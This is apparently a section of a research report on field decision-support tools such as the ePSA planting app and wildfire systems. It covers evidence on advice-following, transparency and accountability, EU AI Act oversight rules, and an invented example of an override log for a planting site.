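The table ranks the factors by the strength of the evidence that they affect what people do with advice. Factors backed by randomised trials of real decisions come first, and those backed only by surveys of intentions come last.

| Factor, strongest evidence first | Best evidence | Tested on field workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that is easy to carry out | Large randomised trial, with fewer overrides and faster work | Only without a control group, when PAWS's developers redesigned patrol routes. The randomised trial was on warehouse packers |
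| Explanations | Two randomised experiments, with better decisions in both but better rejection of wrong advice in only one | No, on factory workers and radiologists |
| Accuracy of the tool | Randomised experiment, with a large effect on following advice and an unclear effect on correct decisions | No, on recruiters |
| Fear of blame | Randomised experiment, with a clear change in meetings but no direct test of the cause | No, on employment caseworkers |
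| Seeing mistakes and being able to adjust the output | Laboratory experiments | No |
| Suggestions instead of automatic decisions | Randomised trial with borderline results | No, on legal analysts |
| Scarcity of overrides | Patterns in past records, with no tool in use | No, on homelessness caseworkers |
| Targets, agency culture and how advice arrives | Interviews, surveys and adherence records | Yes, on forest guards, foresters and fire managers |
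| Perceived usefulness and ease of use | Survey of intentions after a workshop | Yes, on wildlife staff, including rangers |

Factors low in the table have weak evidence behind them but may still be important. Planting targets, for example, could matter more than any factor above them.

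## Do these tools make field decisions more transparent and accountable?

Decision-support tools have made some field decisions easier for managers to see, but there is little evidence that agencies have been held accountable for more of them. Forest guards in Himachal Pradesh, for example, could use the planting app ePSA to send their superiors photographs and ratings of planting sites, but no published study shows that a superior acted on them.

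People often use "transparency" to mean any of three things: that workers can see why a tool recommends something, that superiors can see what workers did with the recommendation, or that the public can find out what the agency decided and challenge it. A tool can provide one of these without the others. For example, patrol software that tracks rangers by GPS shows managers where the rangers went, even if no ranger knows why the software marked a valley as high-risk and no villager can see the map.

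Accountability requires a record of the decision, someone who reviews that record, and a consequence, so visibility alone is not enough. This is a shorter version of a widely used definition by the scholar Mark Bovens. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) explains that definition as someone having to give an account to a forum that can impose consequences. The consequence doesn't have to be a punishment. For example, a superior who agrees that a slope is too rocky can lower the guard's planting target.

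### Can workers see the reasons?

ePSA should have been easy to explain, because 90% of its score came from written rules. Rana and Varshney gave this as one reason for relying on rules so heavily. Users' comments suggest that the app explained some things but not everything. A guard at Badukhar said it showed the shortcomings of a site, while the divisional officer in Sangrah tried it in several places and guessed that the ratings depended on tree density and soil. It was a good guess, since both count towards the score.

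A worker who guesses wrong about why an app rejected a site may argue against the wrong reason. The Sangholi guard blamed a small area of rock, but the app may have applied an exclusion rule, such as the one for heavy use by villagers. If so, showing that most of the ground could support trees would not have addressed the reason for the rejection.

Office staff have had the same problem. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, cite research on the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, where call screeners received very little information about how their risk score worked and made a game of working it out together. This was resourceful, but staff who learn about a tool this way can't be sure they have understood it correctly.

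### What the planting app showed superiors

Officials could use ePSA to report a site's coordinates and rating, along with photographs facing north, south, east and west.

Some guards welcomed this. The guard for the Dhamla beat said that staff could now tell "higher officials whether we have area available on ground for plantations or not", and expected planning to improve. A guard with a target but no good land would otherwise have to plant on bad land or miss the target. A superior might dismiss the guard's complaint about the land as an excuse, especially since a lower target would mean less work for the guard. A poor rating and four photographs would make the complaint more credible.

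However, Rana and Varshney do not describe any case in which a superior lowered a target, moved money to another beat or questioned a site after receiving a report. Their survey came soon after the launch, when there had been little time for this to happen, and no later study appears to have checked. The app therefore created a record and sent it to someone who could review it, but the record had no known consequences.

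Rana and Varshney also published a map of the state's forest divisions, shaded by how many of each division's 2020 planting sites were on land rated poor. This gave outsiders a way to question the department, but the map is easy to misread. A division that planted 100 sites would look worse than one that planted 10, even if the share on poor land was the same. Readers might also blame officials for ignoring advice that most officials had never seen.

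The newer chatbot, WhereToPlant, could make public scrutiny easier because village groups can use it too. Villagers could check the rating of a site the department had chosen and ask the department why it was planting there. There are no published reports of anyone doing so.

### Wildfire records written after the decision

American fire managers keep fuller records in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS). But Noble and Paveglio reported in 2020 that managers used the system mostly to justify and document decisions they had already made.

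A late record is still useful for accountability. If a fire destroys homes, investigators can use the record to find out who chose the strategy and what reasons they gave. But the record is much weaker evidence of how the manager reached the decision. Rapp and colleagues think documentation is likely to help when it gives managers a systematic way to record their reasons, but not when they fill it in just to check a box.

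Running a tool after a decision has been made can also mislead the public. Rapp and colleagues cite research showing that using a tool can make decisions about where to clear flammable vegetation seem more credible. If managers chose the area before running the tool, residents may believe that the analysis led to the choice when it only helped managers defend it.

Even a record that managers write when they make a decision can become inaccurate if they don't update it. Some fire teams use the Incident Strategic Alignment Process, a structured series of discussions in which the team, agency officials and outside partners agree on a strategy. Participants told researchers that decisions seemed to change after these meetings, often without a well-documented reason. This frustrated the people left out of the later decisions and damaged their trust.

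Some of these changes were probably necessary, because a wind shift can ruin a plan within an hour. But if nobody notes the change, the record describes a strategy that is no longer in use. A dated sentence giving the reason for the change and the name of the person who made it would solve much of the problem, even on a busy fire.

### Surveillance and selective reporting

Managers can also use a record that explains a decision to monitor the person who made it. Adensamer and colleagues cite research on how employers can use algorithms to direct, rate, and reward or replace workers. With a log of recommendations and actions, a manager could quickly rank guards by how often they followed the recommendations. Overriding bad advice would then lower a guard's rank as much as overriding good advice.

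The main argument for keeping records anyway is that people decide more carefully when they expect to explain their decisions. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in which people who felt accountable considered more information and were less prone to automation bias. But if guards must justify only their overrides, they can skip the paperwork by following the tool, which would encourage automation bias. Agencies could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where the worker followed the advice.

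Workers who expect scrutiny may also hide some sites from their superiors, as Rana and Varshney feared. ePSA makes this harder because it rates every square in the state, whether or not an official reports it. Taking photographs in four directions makes it harder for a guard to show only the best view, although the guard still decides where to stand.

Selective reporting is a bigger risk when workers supply a tool's data. At the child-welfare agency that Saxena and Guha studied for two years, caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into the algorithms. A worker who enters the data can change a recommendation by changing that data, and no override will appear in the log. Forest guards could influence WhereToPlant in a similar way through their notes on its ratings.

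Taking the choice away from staff doesn't necessarily prevent abuse either, as in Senegal, where selecting audits by algorithm did not reduce corruption.

### Who is responsible when the advice is wrong?

If a guard plants on a highly rated slope and most of the saplings die, the guard can blame the rating, the developers can blame the satellite data, and the department can point out that the guard was free to plant elsewhere. Adensamer and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum", in which it is unclear who is responsible for a decision made partly by a person and partly by software. They cite a laboratory study suggesting that people find it easier to shift blame for a bad result when they have delegated the task to a machine rather than to another person.

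Conversely, all the blame can fall on the worker. Staff may remain formally responsible for a decision while losing much of their practical influence over it. Adensamer and colleagues argue that "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making". By this principle, a guard could be responsible for failing to check the soil, but not for an error in the satellite data or a target that left no better option.

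It is reasonable to hold field workers responsible for the result if they are free to override the advice and have the time and knowledge to check it. This is less reasonable when a guard can't see the reason for a rating, or when a superior would criticise the guard for departing from it.

To find such problems in advance, Adensamer and colleagues developed a questionnaire called VerA with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. An organisation lists everyone involved with a tool, then records who decides whether to adopt it and who develops, uses and evaluates it. It also records who must deal with failures, who has the authority to make changes, and how staff can complain.

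VerA then points out possible gaps and conflicts. If a forest department held its guards responsible for wrong ratings that only a software company could correct, VerA would flag the mismatch. It would also flag a tool whose evaluators had other duties connected with it, such as ePSA, whose developers also ran the survey of its users.

The pandemic prevented Adensamer and colleagues from testing VerA in real organisations as they had planned, so they relied on comments from experts and from representatives of workers and industry. A list of responsibilities, even one that works well, only identifies who should answer for a problem, and someone still has to ask them to do so.

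### What agencies owe local people

People who live in or near a forest usually have less access to a recommendation than anyone else involved, even though they may have the most to lose if it is bad. Forest Foresight, a tool developed by WWF Netherlands and its partners, uses satellite radar and other data to predict where forest loss is likely up to six months ahead. Governments can use the predictions to decide where to send officers. If a prediction is wrong, or the people clearing land have a right to do so, officers may confront villagers who have done nothing illegal.

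*Guidelines to Use Forest Foresight in Line with Human Rights* (Pacheco Rodriguez and Lopez Torres, 2025) sets out what governments should do to prevent this. Before using the tool, a government should find out who has rights to the land, including customary rights that may not appear in official records. It should obtain the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples for any activity that could affect their rights or resources. It should also prevent officers from profiling people by ethnicity or origin, and involve local communities in interpreting the predictions.

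The guidelines also cover all three parts of accountability. Governments should report on how they use the predictions and share the reports for comment. Communities and human rights organisations should help monitor that use. Officers should follow a code of conduct and face sanctions for breaking it. People harmed by an operation should be able to complain in court and through other channels.

The guidelines are recommendations and do not prescribe a particular way to check whether governments follow them. There appears to be no published evaluation of how well any government has followed them. The guidelines also contain little about officers' own judgement, such as what an officer should do after reaching a predicted site and concluding that the prediction was wrong.

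Openness can also conflict with enforcement. Forest Foresight's code and data are open, but Pacheco Rodriguez and Lopez Torres warn governments against leaks that could undermine their work. If a government published next week's patrol areas, illegal loggers could go elsewhere. It could instead wait some months before publishing the predictions and what officers found. By then the information would be less useful to loggers, but communities could still use it to see whether officers kept visiting the same villages without good reason.

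### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks, includes a rule about overrides for "high-risk" systems, a legal category with extra requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output.

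Most of the field workers in this research could already override their tools, so a right to override them would change little. The article also mentions automation bias but not the opposite error of rejecting good advice, which did more harm among the bail judges and recruiters. It does not itself require anyone to record or explain an override. It also would not help a guard who agrees with a poor rating but has to plant anyway to meet a target.

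The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to interpret the Act's list of high-risk uses. The table applies the draft to the kinds of tools that field workers use. The wildfire rows follow the Commission's own examples, and the others are inferences from its reasoning.

| Tool | Likely to be high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
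| Ratings of planting sites | No | No use on the list appears to cover choosing land for trees |
| Maps of poaching risk | No, unless they assess particular people | The law-enforcement entries on predicting crime do not cover maps of places |
| Rankings of businesses for routine inspections | Usually not | The law-enforcement entries exclude administrative checks |
| Forecasts of wildfire spread | No | They are not intended to decide where to send crews |
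| Recommendations on where to send fire crews | Yes | The list covers tools for dispatching emergency services |
| Scores for how rangers perform on patrol | Yes | The list covers monitoring or evaluating workers |

An agency can't avoid the high-risk category just by leaving the final decision to a person. In the Commission's example, a system that recommends how to allocate staff to a wildfire is high-risk even though it "does not replace human decision-making". But the draft exempts a tool that interprets wildfire risk in advance and helps to prioritise firefighters and equipment, because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm its output. The draft seems to distinguish recommending an action from preparing information for one. That distinction may be hard to apply to a map that rates every ridge, since the highest rating looks much like a recommendation.

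The rule on monitoring workers could also affect how agencies record overrides. Another of the Commission's examples, software that suggests busy areas to food couriers, is not high-risk. Couriers can ignore the suggestions without penalty, and the company keeps no record of who did. A patrol tool that automatically logged each ranger's overrides and rated the ranger on them would probably be high-risk. The Commission exempts a system that only compiles attendance records employees have entered themselves, without scoring or flagging anyone. A simple log that rangers fill in and managers read might also be exempt.

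None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, according to the National Law Review. Public authorities may have longer to bring older tools into line. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from datalawgy, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for them. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, so the classifications in the table could change.

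### An override log for one planting site

A forest department could keep a useful log without new software. The example below is invented, but it draws on problems that guards in Himachal Pradesh described. It starts in May, about two months before planting, to leave time to look for alternatives.

| Entry | Date | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2 May 2027 | Before opening the tool, the guard plans to plant 4 hectares on a north-facing slope |
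| Advice | 2 May 2027 | Low suitability, mainly because the slope has few trees. The nearest medium-rated land is 2 km away |
| Final choice | 6 May 2027 | Plant the slope anyway |
| Reason | 6 May 2027 | The slope was pine forest until a fire in 2024, and the soil was 60 cm deep in five test pits. Villagers graze animals on the medium-rated land |
| Reviewer | 20 May 2027 | An officer from a neighbouring range visits, confirms the soil depth and finds 1 hectare of rock |
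| Consequence | 25 May 2027 | The divisional officer approves 3 hectares, cuts the guard's target by 1 hectare and reports the fire to the tool's developers |
| Survival after three years | July 2030 | 205 of 330 tagged saplings are alive (62%), compared with 64% at five medium-rated sites planted nearby in the same season |

The first entry shows that the guard chose the slope before seeing the advice. The reason is specific enough for someone else to check, unlike "local knowledge" or "site is suitable". The reviewer comes from another range because the guard's own range officer may have a planting target to meet, and so a motive to approve the site.

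The survival figure is hard to interpret without the comparison to the medium-rated sites. If only 20% of the saplings had survived, the guard's choice might look like a mistake, but a drought could have killed just as many at those sites. The actual gap of two percentage points is too small to mean much. The override seems to have protected the villagers' grazing without a clear loss of trees, although one site is weak evidence about the guard's judgement or the tool's accuracy.

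To learn more, the department would need similar entries for many sites, including those where guards followed the advice. Reviewing every site would be expensive, but the department could review a random sample. A sample of one in ten of the 1,546 sites from the 2020 monsoon season would have required about 155 visits across the state.

The department could also publish the results so that villagers could question them. Each beat has only one guard, so removing names would not be enough to protect the guards' privacy. The department could instead publish totals for each range, and show each site's full entry to the village beside it before planting begins, while villagers can still object.
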